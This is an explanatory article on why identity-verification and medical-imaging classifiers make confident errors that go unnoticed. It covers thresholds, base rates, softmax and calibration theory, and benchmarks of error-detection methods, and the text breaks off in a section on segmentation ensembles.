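# Undetected computer vision errors in identity verification and medical imaging

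## What the systems do and how their errors are counted

Computer vision systems now help make decisions that people used to make by eye. Banks, government agencies and online platforms use them to decide whether a photographed identity document is genuine and whether it belongs to the person holding the phone. Hospitals and screening programmes use them to look for disease in X-rays, mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and photographs of the retina. In both fields the software turns an image into a score and compares the score with a cut-off, called a threshold, to reach a decision. Some of these decisions are wrong, and usually nothing on the screen distinguishes them from correct ones.

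### A remote identity check

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies, divide identity checks into resolution (picking out one unique person), validation (confirming that the document and the details on it are genuine) and verification (confirming that the applicant is the person the issuer gave the document to). Staff can do these checks face to face or over video. The guidelines also allow a "remote unattended" check, which is fully automated and doesn't require the applicant to deal with a person.

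Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, asks applicants to use a phone to photograph the front and back of their ID card and then their own face, according to the flow chart *Identity proofing with a state-issued ID* (2024). Software reads the name, date of birth and address off the card. Login.gov then compares the name, birth date and Social Security number with records from issuing agencies or other authoritative sources. This comparison stops people from using an invented identity, but does little to stop a forger who has put a new photo beside a real person's details.

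Document validation is the automated decision whether the card itself is genuine. The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements*, a test standard from an industry body for login technology, separates counterfeits, made from scratch outside the issuing authority, from forgeries, which are genuine documents with an altered section. Digital tampering can leave a wrong font, misaligned text, or a faint box around a letter where the background print breaks off. Genuine cards also carry security features such as holograms, colour-shifting ink and microprinting. But the FIDO Alliance warns that the software may not check every feature on a card, since a phone camera working in visible light cannot pick up all of them. Some documents hold a chip with digitally signed data, which gives much stronger proof if the software reads it.

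The software then compares the selfie with the portrait on the card. It reduces each face to a list of numbers, computes how similar the lists are, and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. Liveness detection, also called presentation attack detection, checks that the selfie comes from a live person and not from a printed photo, a mask or another screen. A fraudster can try to bypass the camera by feeding a fabricated video straight into the system, which the FIDO Alliance classes separately as an injection attack.

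Renwick (2026) points out in *A biometric match is evidence, not the whole identity decision* that these are separate decisions that need separate evidence. Their errors also combine differently for honest applicants and fraudsters. An honest applicant has to pass every check, so if three checks each independently refuse 4% of honest people, about 11.5% of honest people fail at least one. Results from an earlier round of US government testing fit this pattern. Only 5% of more than 3,000 combinations of systems correctly verified at least 90% of legitimate users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. A fraudster often has fewer checks to defeat. Someone with a stolen but genuine passport correctly passes document validation, so only the face comparison and the liveness check can stop them. Similarly, someone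 with a counterfeit bearing their own portrait correctly passes the face comparison.

### A medical image classifier

A computer stores a scan as a grid of brightness values. Developers train a neural network on many scans with known diagnoses, adjusting its internal numbers until its output tends to be high for diseased cases and low for healthy ones. After training, the network applies the same calculation to each new scan. The last step (often a function called softmax) gives a number between 0 and 1, which vendors may rescale. Mammography products commonly show a score from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100, according to *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*.

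The score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold, and studies of the same product have used very different ones. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* tested version 1.1.7.1 of Lunit Insight MMG and treated scores of 10 or more as grounds for recalling the woman, as the developer recommended. A Turkish study, one of 13 reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), used the same version with a threshold of 30.44, which its researchers had derived from their own test data. A mammogram scoring 20 would count as suspicious in the first study and as normal in the second.

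What a wrong score does to a patient depends on where the clinic puts the software, and there are three main arrangements.

**Triage** can mean two practices with very different risks. *Product Classification*, from the US medical device regulator FDA, defines triage and notification software as a tool that moves urgent scans up the queue and gives no other information about them. If the software misses a stroke, a radiologist still reads the scan in its normal turn. The other practice is filtering. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* describes software that marks some patients as normal, so that no clinician interprets their images. In the screening studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, such filters removed 20% to 70% of exams.

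**Second reader.** In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Software can replace one of them. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes workflows in which the software's reading counts as the second reading if it agrees with the first radiologist's. If they disagree, a second radiologist reads the exam. When the first radiologist and the software both miss a cancer, no one else reviews the exam. Some of the studies in Sossavi and colleagues' review used a simpler rule and recalled the woman if either reader found something.

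A **stand-alone reader** is software that decides by itself. In January 2026, Sossavi and colleagues left stand-alone results out of their pooled analysis because they had no direct counterpart in clinical practice. In September, the company Vara obtained European certification for software that reports normal screening mammograms in 32 countries without a radiologist's direct review, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). A filter is also a stand-alone reader for the exams it clears, even if the product is labeled as something else.

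### Error rates and thresholds

The two fields count the same mistakes under different names. Accepting a forged passport corresponds to missing a tumour, and refusing an honest applicant corresponds to flagging a healthy patient. Medicine usually counts successes instead of failures, using sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a system flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged.

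| | Document validation | Face comparison | Liveness detection | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud passed, or disease missed | False accept rate: share of fake documents accepted | False match rate: share of different-person pairs declared the same | Share of attacks accepted as live (APCER) | 100% minus sensitivity |
| Honest person refused, or healthy person flagged | False reject rate: share of genuine documents refused | False non-match rate: share of same-person pairs declared different | Share of live people rejected as attacks (BPCER) | 100% minus specificity |
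| No decision | Failure to acquire a usable image | Failure to extract a face | Failed capture | Unreadable or unclassified exam |

The US Department of Homeland Security uses these measures in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of tests of commercial products. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* covers the face comparison track. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers the liveness track, where APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate and BPCER for "bona fide" presentation classification error rate.

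For any given system, there is a trade-off between the first two rows of the table. A stricter threshold on a document check stops more forgeries but also refuses more genuine cards. In the largest worked example, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier version of Vara's software on about a million Norwegian mammography exams from 2004 to 2021. The national cancer registry already held the outcomes. The researchers tried several thresholds, each labelling a fixed share of exams as negative. The table below counts every exam above the threshold as flagged, and its specificities are calculated from the published counts.

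| Share of exams labelled negative | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers among the negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.3% | 50.3% | 363 |
| 70% | 90.6% | 70.5% | 732 |
| 80% | 86.7% | 80.5% | 1,038 |
| 90% | 80.2% | 90.5% | 1,539 |

The software is the same in every row. A programme that uses it to spare radiologists 90% of the reading instead of 50% leaves about four times as many cancers among the images that nobody reads.

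Researchers often summarize such a table with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing products, but it does not show how many patients a clinic will miss at the threshold it uses.

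### A worked example

Error rates also don't show how rarity affects the number of errors. Suppose 100,000 people apply for an account, 1% of them fraudulently. The identity check refuses 10% of honest applicants and accepts 5% of fraudulent ones.

| | Refused | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
| Fraudulent | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Total | 10,850 | 89,150 | 100,000 |

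The check stops 95% of the frauds, but 9,900 of its 10,850 refusals (91%) are of honest people, because there are 99 honest applicants for every fraud. Even if the false reject rate fell to 1%, honest people would still make up about half of those refused. The 50 successful frauds are among 89,150 accepted applicants, roughly one in 1,800, so looking for them by hand would mean rechecking nearly everyone.

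In the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 document test, one real product refused only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. At those rates, it would refuse 594 honest people and pass 138 frauds among the same 100,000 applicants. That is about a seventeenth as many wrongful refusals as in the first example but nearly three times as many successful frauds, and an operator who judged the two systems by complaints would choose the second.

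The same arithmetic applies to screening, where disease is rare. Hovda and colleagues flagged the 3% of exams with the highest scores, about 30,500 in all, and these included 5,215 cancers. The other 83% of flagged exams were of women who received no cancer diagnosis at that screening or before the next one was due. That error rate may be acceptable in a programme where a flag leads to a closer look, but it would make a flag alone a poor basis for telling a woman that she has cancer.

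### Silent errors

A silent error is a wrong output that comes with no warning because the system's confidence looks the same as it does for a correct output. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, define it in nearly the same way, as a wrong prediction with a high confidence score, a number meant to rank outputs from likely right to likely wrong. The classifier and the safeguard that should catch its mistake must therefore both fail on the same image. They add that this can happen often even when a classifier is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy on average.

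Other failures are apparent when they happen. A blurred photograph, for example, prompts a request for a new one. The government's document test counts system errors separately from false accepts and false rejects. The software in the Norwegian study could process only exams with exactly four images, so an exam with five would get no score and a radiologist would know to read it. Vara's product has an "unclassified" band for exams it cannot classify confidently, and those also go to radiologists. Reported errors cause delays and may affect some people more than others, but someone knows that a decision is still outstanding.

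In tests by NIST and others, poor image quality scores did not always predict face-matching failures (Singal, 2026, *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*). A system can therefore ask for a new picture when the old one would have matched.

A refusal does not count as a reported error either. Login.gov's help page *Issues taking a photo of myself* advises users who get the message "We couldn't match your selfie to your ID" to avoid glare and make sure their whole face is visible. An impostor can get that message, and so can the card's rightful owner in bad light. The owner knows that the system is wrong, but the operator sees only a failed match.

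Vara's software computes two scores, one for clearing normal exams and another, called the safety net, for picking out likely cancers. In the Norwegian data, with the threshold set to clear 70% of exams, the software labelled as negative 107 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. None of the 107 ranked in the top 10% on the safety net score. In 12 of them, both radiologists had independently rated the breast 3 or higher on a five-point scale of suspicion. These women were diagnosed because people were reading every exam, and they would have received a normal result if the software had been clearing exams by itself.

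### When the correct answer arrives

Counting silent errors requires ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the system. Laboratory testers have it from the start. For example, the Department of Homeland Security's testers knew which cards were fake because a lab run by the department's own investigators had supplied them. In daily use, the correct answer may come late, for only some cases, or never.

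The main difficulty in counting cancer screening errors is delay. If the programme recalls a woman, she may have a biopsy, which settles the matter fairly soon. After a clear result there is no biopsy, so a missed tumour shows up only through symptoms or at a later screening. An interval cancer is one found between a clear exam and the next scheduled one. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* required a normal follow-up at three years to be reasonably sure that a negative case was truly negative.

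Measured accuracy changes when later diagnoses are included. In the Norwegian study, the software had an AUROC of 0.974 when judged only against the cancers that radiologists found at screening. When Hovda and colleagues added the 1,812 interval cancers, the AUROC fell to 0.921, although the software's scores had not changed. Later diagnoses can also show that an apparent false alarm was correct. The 3% of exams with the highest scores included 344 that preceded an interval cancer, and both radiologists had rated 226 of those as negative. Anyone grading the software on the day of the exam would have counted all 344 as false alarms. Some interval cancers develop only after the exam, so the number of "missed" cancers depends partly on how "missed" is defined.

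Identity checks have no equivalent of a cancer registry. Evidence about wrongful refusals is incomplete because some people complain or try again, while others give up. Login.gov lets an applicant fail five times before imposing a six-hour wait, and offers an in-person check at a post office. If an applicant passes there, the operator has some evidence that the earlier refusals were wrong. But the records don't distinguish a genuine applicant who gives up from a fraudster who was stopped.

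When a system accepts a forged document, the error may never be discovered. The applicant has no reason to complain, and nobody schedules a second check. The person whose details the forger copied may find out when a debt collector writes, or an investigator may come across the account while working on another case. According to its flow chart, Login.gov discards the images once it has checked the document's authenticity. This protects the applicant's privacy but leaves no image to re-examine if the decision is later questioned.

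## Theory: why a wrong answer looks like a right one

When no registry or investigator supplies the correct answer, the software's confidence score is the only possible warning of an error. But the same calculation produces both the answer and the score, so whatever causes a wrong answer also tends to raise the score for that answer.

### What softmax compares

A classification network ends with one raw number for each class it was trained on, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. For n classes with logits f₁ to fₙ, the number for class k is

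pₖ = exp(fₖ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(fₙ))

The largest of these numbers, the maximum softmax probability, usually serves as the confidence score.

Only the differences between logits affect the result. Adding 100 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, which cancels. With two classes, the formula reduces to

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

where the gap is the winning logit minus the losing one. A gap of 5 gives 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995, whatever the image shows.

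In a chest X-ray classifier with two classes, pneumonia and normal, the softmax formula converts logits of 12 and 7 into a confidence of 0.993. Logits of −20 and −25 give the same confidence, because the score depends only on the gap between the logits and not on how well either class fits the image. If a clerk uploads a knee X-ray by mistake, the formula still divides the whole probability between pneumonia and normal, because it has no term for "neither".

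Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a network trained only to separate cats from dogs. It may confidently mislabel an airplane that has some feature separating the two animals. In one experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network represented the dogs with internal features similar to those of cats, because training had not rewarded features that distinguish the two. Detecting the dogs by a standard measure of distance from the training images gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

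### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of a common type of network can rise as images become more unusual. These networks use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

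The proof takes an image x and multiplies all its pixel values by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled image eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gap between the logits of any two classes is

gap = α (v₁ − v₂)·x + (a₁ − a₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the region's weights for the two classes and a₁ and a₂ are constants. The first term grows in proportion to α while the second stays fixed. The leading class therefore pulls ahead without limit, and its softmax confidence approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting image, as long as no region gives two classes identical weights. Dividing all the logits by a constant afterwards, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help, because the gap still grows without limit.

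Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to real images, as Hein and colleagues point out. They therefore also ran experiments, including one with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Multiplying random noise by a median factor of 8.1 was enough to bring the network to 99.9% confidence. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the noise images.

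The results with ordinary photographs are more relevant, because no clinic receives random noise. The same network had an average confidence of 0.949 on new photographs of the kinds it was trained on and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, for which every possible answer was wrong. This difference was too small to make confidence a good filter. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

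Other researchers have found that networks are often less confident on unfamiliar inputs than the theorem suggests. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets and found that as inputs became less familiar, outputs often drifted towards a constant. That constant was close to the best guess possible without seeing the image, which in classification is the share of each class in the training data. Unfamiliar images tended to produce weaker internal signals, so the network's built-in constants determined the output. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a related pattern in which the gap between the top logit and the rest is generally wider for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

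These findings are compatible with the theorem. Hein and colleagues made the input ever larger, whereas Kang and colleagues' images mostly made the internal signal smaller. The drift also has exceptions, including adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to fool a network. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet specify when to rely on the drift.

Even when the drift occurs, it may not be safe in medicine. If half the training scans showed disease, a network that falls back on how common each class was in training will report a 50% chance of disease, which looks uncertain. But if 98% of the training scans were healthy, it will report a 2% chance, and the clinic will read that as a clear scan.

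### Calibration is an average

Developers often respond to overconfidence by calibrating the model. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is correct | score = t) = t, for every t between 0 and 1

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 10,000 scans the same score of 0.95. The score is accurate for the group, so about 500 of the answers will be wrong. But no threshold can separate the wrong answers from the correct ones, because they all have the same score. A cut-off at 0.95 accepts all of them, and a cut-off at 0.96 sends all of them to a radiologist.

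The errors may also be concentrated in certain patients. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a cancer-risk model that gives a group of people a score of 0.6. Because the model is calibrated, 60% of the group have cancer. But the group could consist of two subgroups of equal size, one in which everybody has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The score would then be off by 40 percentage points for every person.

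Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a formula that splits a model's expected error into separate parts:

expected error = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is the mismatch between scores and average outcomes. Grouping loss comes from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. If we measure error as the squared difference in the probability of cancer, the example has a calibration loss of 0 and a grouping loss of 0.4² = 0.16. Irreducible loss is the uncertainty that would remain if the true probabilities were known.

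A clinic can check calibration by counting outcomes, but grouping loss is much harder to measure. Each patient either has cancer or doesn't, and nobody observes whether the probability for that patient was 20% or 100%. These individual probabilities generally can't be estimated, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on grouping loss instead. They divide images with the same score into regions and compare the average outcomes across regions.

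### Ranking and selective classification

To catch errors, a score has to rank wrong answers below correct ones, which is a separate property from calibration. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, show that a score can have either property without the other. The model that scores every scan 0.95 is perfectly calibrated but does not rank the scans. Another model might score all its correct answers 0.52 and all its wrong ones 0.51. It would be badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two numbers would catch every error.

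Recalibration therefore does little to expose silent errors. Rabanser and Papernot point out that if the clinic accepts the same share of cases, any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same images above the cut-off. With two classes, dividing the logits by 2 reduces a gap of 10 between them to 5 and lowers the confidence from 0.99995 to 0.993. Every other score falls too, but the order stays the same. With more than two classes, dividing the logits can reorder some cases, but the benefit is small.

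Selective classification puts the ranking to work. The model decides only when its score g(x) reaches a threshold τ, and a person decides the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the result with two quantities, which for a set of N test images are

coverage = (images with g(x) ≥ τ) / N

risk = (wrong answers with g(x) ≥ τ) / (images with g(x) ≥ τ)

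Coverage is the share of images that the model decides, and risk is its error rate on those images. The wrong answers in the second formula are the silent errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this with a network that classified 93.54% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The table converts some of their published rates into counts per 10,000 images.

| Coverage | Risk | Images sent to a person | Silent errors |
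|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.46% | 0 | 646 |
| 93.2% | 3.80% | 682 | 354 |
| 89.7% | 2.61% | 1,034 | 234 |
| 78.6% | 0.92% | 2,144 | 72 |

Using the threshold to send about a fifth of the images to a person removes almost nine-tenths of the silent errors. The remaining 72 errors have high scores, so removing them would mean sending even more correct answers for review.

Rabanser and Papernot note that with a perfect ranking, a model with accuracy A could decide a share A of all cases without error, because every wrong answer would be at the bottom of the list. This network could then decide about 93.5% of images with no mistakes. At nearly the same coverage, it actually got 3.8% of its decisions wrong.

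Geifman and El-Yaniv also give a method for choosing the threshold with a statistical guarantee. An operator can, for example, ask for a risk of at most 1% and be 99.9% sure of getting it. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. Jaeger and colleagues found that such guarantees began to fail on artificially corrupted photographs, as the theory predicts.

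### Shortcuts raise confidence in the wrong answer

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being what the network is meant to detect. In a two-class network, the last layer multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds the results to get the gap between the logits. A shortcut enters this sum in the same way as a sign of disease.

Suppose a hospital puts a marker on X-rays taken at the bedside, where the sickest patients are. The marker helps predict disease, so training gives it a large positive weight. Now suppose a healthy patient has a bedside X-ray. The appearance of the lungs contributes −2 to the gap, which by itself would give a correct answer of "normal" with a confidence of 0.88. But the marker contributes +5, so the total is +3 and the network reports disease with a confidence of 0.95. A stronger shortcut would make the network more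 confident in the same wrong answer. If the marker had contributed +8, the confidence would have been 0.998.

A test at the same hospital may not reveal the problem. If 95% of the patients who score 0.95 there are ill, the score is perfectly calibrated. A second hospital might put the same marker on every X-ray. The model would make the same calculation and still produce 0.95, even if most of the patients with that score were healthy. Audits across hospitals could measure how often real medical models depend on such features.

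### One number from hundreds of features

The network's last layer also discards information that might have exposed a mistake. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, work out how much. Just before the logits, the network holds a list of D internal features, φ. For ViT-B/16, a widely used image model, D is 768. The logits are

z = Wφ + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. The confidence score s is the largest softmax value of z. By the chain rule, the direction in feature space along which s changes fastest is

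∇s = Wᵀu

where u lists how quickly s changes with each logit. Whatever the values in W and u, the product is a single arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. If the features change by a small amount δ, the score changes by approximately ∇s·δ. That product is zero whenever δ is at right angles to the arrow, which leaves 767 independent directions in which the features can move without noticeably changing the confidence.

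Shin and Kim stress that this is a local result. The arrow points in a different direction for each image, and a large enough move in another direction may still change the score. The limit is stricter with only two classes, because the score then depends on the features only through (w₁ − w₂)·φ, where w₁ and w₂ are the two rows of W. The arrow lies along the same line for every image, and movement of any size in the 767 directions at right angles to it leaves the score exactly the same, so a typical tumour and a strange artefact could differ in all of those directions and both score 0.97.

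Discarding much of this variation is probably harmless. A cancer score, for example, shouldn't change because a patient has broad shoulders. The loss matters only if the discarded directions show that an image is unusual for the class the network has chosen. Shin and Kim found that they sometimes do, and built an error detector that uses them. But they acknowledge that it can't detect a misclassified image that is typical of the class it was wrongly assigned.

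### Likeness is not identity

Face comparison has an additional problem, because it measures how similar two faces are, while the operator wants to know whether they belong to the same person. Identical twins may accurately get a very high similarity score, and the error comes from treating that similarity as proof of identity. Similarly, a woman may look quite different from her ten-year-old passport photo. A low score would be accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the photo shows someone else.

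A better confidence score for the comparison would not fix this, because even complete certainty that two faces are 98% similar adds no information about whether they belong to twins.

Fraudsters can also look for victims who resemble them. Suppose testers pair strangers at random and find a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. An impostor with one stolen passport is unlikely to pass. But someone with 10,000 stolen portraits could compare them all with his own face and use the best match. If each comparison is independent, he has a 63% chance of finding at least one portrait that passes, even though the false match rate is correct for random pairs.

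Document validation has a similar gap between what it measures and what it decides. The software looks for signs of forgery and passes the document if it finds none. How much a pass is worth depends on how often forgeries show signs that the software can find:

odds of forgery after a pass = odds before × P(no sign | forged) / P(no sign | genuine)

For the government-tested product that passed 13.8% of fakes and 99.4% of genuine documents, a pass would lower a 1% chance of fraud to about 0.14%. But that figure relies on the average pass rate for all the forgeries in the test. If a forger leaves out a feature that a phone camera can't pick up and gets everything else right, the software is about as likely to pass the forgery as a genuine card. A pass then provides almost no evidence that the card is genuine, but the output is the same as for any other pass.

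### Which errors a model could signal

Some silent errors are avoidable in principle. Rabanser and Papernot separate the causes in a formula for the shortfall between a real selective classifier and one with a perfect ranking:

shortfall ≤ irreducible noise + limits of the model + ranking error + sampling error + other causes

The other causes include imperfect training and distribution shift, a difference between the training images and those the model processes in use. Developers can reduce every term except the first with larger models, more data or better scores, although changing one term often affects another.

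An unfamiliar image is the clearest case of an error that a system could signal. The knee X-ray differs visibly from every chest X-ray in the training data, and a separate check could catch it. One approach is to train several networks and see whether they disagree. Li and colleagues give the standard formula, in which entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

entropy of the average output = average entropy of each output + disagreement between networks

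The first term on the right represents uncertainty in the data, and the second represents uncertainty about which network is correct. The table shows the calculation, in bits, for two networks that estimate the probability of disease.

| Outputs of the two networks | Total | Average within each | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
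| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

An ambiguous image should produce the first row, and an unfamiliar image would ideally produce the second. Two networks will produce the third row if they are both right, but also if they learned the same shortcut.

Li and colleagues doubt that disagreement between networks can solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar images. As the amount of training data grows, the networks disagree less, although unfamiliar images still exist. The researchers also tried adding a class for "anything else", but it worked only when the training examples resembled the unfamiliar images that came later. Detecting a new scanner is also difficult because developers usually want a medical model to give the same answer whichever hospital's scanner took the image. A network that does this will also tend to give the same confidence, which makes its confidence score a poor way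 to detect a new scanner.

If an image is ambiguous, such as a shadow that could equally be a scar or a tumour, a good model can report a 50% chance of a tumour, which is at least a warning. It can't identify which of these patients have tumours, because the image doesn't contain that information. The worse case is an image that looks clearly healthy because the evidence is missing. Jaeger and colleagues list missing evidence among the causes of error even on familiar kinds of images. If dense tissue completely hides a tumour, and only one in 200 women with such a mammogram has cancer, the correct estimate from that image is 0.5%. The woman with the tumour still gets the wrong answer, and no recalculation from the same image can improve it.

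Bungert and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs of skin lesions. Some malignant lesions from one cancer centre were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant ones in the training data. They looked like typical benign lesions, and the classifier confidently mislabelled some of them. Training on more examples from that centre might help if the photographs show some subtle difference from benign lesions. Otherwise, only a biopsy or another kind of test can separate them.

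Wrong training labels can produce confident errors too. If annotators consistently label one type of cancer as benign, the network learns to do the same, and its confidence rises with every example. A test set labelled by the same people would then count the errors as correct. Occasional random mistakes tend to make the network less confident instead, because similar images carry different labels. A wrong label can also make a correct answer count as an error. Bungert and colleagues describe a lesion that was not labelled benign, although its features lay deep among those of benign lesions. They suggest that this type of lesion may have been rare in the training data, or that the label was wrong, in which case the "silent error" would be a correct answer.

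None of this shows how often silent errors occur in use. The theorem on ReLU networks proves that confident outputs exist far from the training data, but not that anyone will upload such an image. The blind spot in the features is a geometric property and does not give an error rate. Even the figure of 500 errors in 10,000 scans depends on the model being calibrated for the clinic's patients. The clinic can check that only by finding out what conditions those patients actually had.

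## Benchmark tests of methods meant to detect errors

Researchers can test error-detection methods on images whose diagnoses are already known, without waiting for a clinic's follow-up records. They run a classifier on the images, mark each answer right or wrong, and check whether the method's score ranks the right answers above the wrong ones. Most of these benchmarks compare newer scores with softmax confidence, which classifiers already produce, and so far the newer scores have seldom done much better.

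### History: the benchmarks of 2022 and 2023

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs. One method ran the same network ten times with different parts randomly switched off (dropout) and averaged the outputs. Another trained a second network to predict how much probability the first had given to the true answer. The paper graded each score by its failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

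Softmax confidence detected errors much better than chance, with a failure AUROC over 0.75 on every dataset. None of the more advanced scores beat it consistently. Even with a threshold that sent 20% of the correct answers to a person for review, they all missed a very high share of the errors on most datasets.

Jaeger and colleagues objected to scoring methods by failure AUROC alone. Some methods change the classifier itself, and so change which mistakes it makes. Such a method could score higher by making the classifier worse, if the added mistakes were easy to detect. The researchers proposed using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over every possible threshold.

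Suppose a model classifies four scans and gets one wrong. If the misclassified scan has the third-highest score, the error rate is 0 when the clinic accepts only the top one or two scans, 1/3 when it accepts the top three and 1/4 when it accepts all four. The average of these four rates is 14.6%. It would be 6.3% if the misclassified scan had the lowest score and 52.1% if it had the highest.

Bernhardt and colleagues decided against measures such as AURC because a more accurate classifier scores better on them even if its confidence score is no better at finding errors. Failure AUROC is suited to comparing error-detection methods on a fixed classifier, while AURC is closer to what a patient experiences because it counts undetected errors. The choice of measure did not change the main result. Jaeger and colleagues, working mostly with everyday photographs, found that softmax confidence or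 its dropout version was best or close to best in nearly all their tests. The exceptions were tests with images of things outside the trained classes, where some methods designed to detect unfamiliar images did better.

They also found that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can hide errors. If one of two logits exceeds the other by 20, the softmax confidence should be about two billionths below 1. A standard 32-bit number can't represent a value that close to 1, so the computer stores exactly 1, and the image ties with every other image stored that way. For one network tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, the confidence was rounded to 1 for 82% of the images. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the failure AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949, a larger gain than most newer scores have achieved.

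Bungert and colleagues then applied the same measure to medical and cell images under several kinds of distribution shift. The table gives their AURC results as percentages. The last column shows whichever of the nine scores did best on the shifted images, which a clinic could not know in advance.

| Shift | Softmax, familiar images | Softmax, shifted images | Best score, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
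| Chest X-rays from another source | 15.3 | 23.1 | 22.1 |
| Skin photographs from another clinic | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Skin photographs of unfamiliar lesion types | 0.5 | 49.3 | 45.5 |
| CT scans of unfamiliar lung nodule types | 6.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| Cell microscopy from other batches | 13.3 | 32.4 | 31.8 |

In every row, the shift worsened results far more than the best confidence score could improve them. On unfamiliar lesion types, the classifier and its confidence score together did about as well as chance. The best method also varied from case to case. One score outperformed all the others on skin photographs from a New York cancer centre but fell behind on those from a Barcelona hospital. Averaging over dropout runs helped on brightened chest X-rays but hurt on darkened ones. Bungert and colleagues concluded that no score reliably prevented silent errors.

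*Failure detection in biomedical image classification under realistic distribution shifts* (Steinmetz, Frouin, Morard and Buvat, 2026) is a later large-scale evaluation. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) cites it and the 2022 study as evidence that no confidence score consistently outperforms simple baselines.

### Ensembles

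An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. Its output is typically the average of their outputs, and disagreement among the networks can be a warning of a possible error.

Comparing the outputs of several networks catches more errors when the networks make mistakes on different images. Suppose three networks each classify scans as healthy or diseased, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, which the method does not guarantee, all three are wrong together on only 0.1% of scans, and they disagree whenever just one or two are wrong. If they always fail on the same scans, all three are wrong together on 10%, and the ensemble gives no warning of these errors.

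In Bernhardt and colleagues' tests, ensembles of three networks were somewhat more accurate than single networks. On retinal photographs, for example, the AUROC for detecting disease rose from 0.899 to 0.918. But the ensembles were not consistently better at identifying their remaining errors.

Ensembles have done better at segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or tumour. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested methods on five public collections of 3D scans, with shifts such as a change of scanner or hospital. The most reliable warning came from comparing the outlines that different networks drew of the same scan, using the Dice score:

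Dice = 2 × (volume inside both outlines) / (volume of the first + volume of the second)

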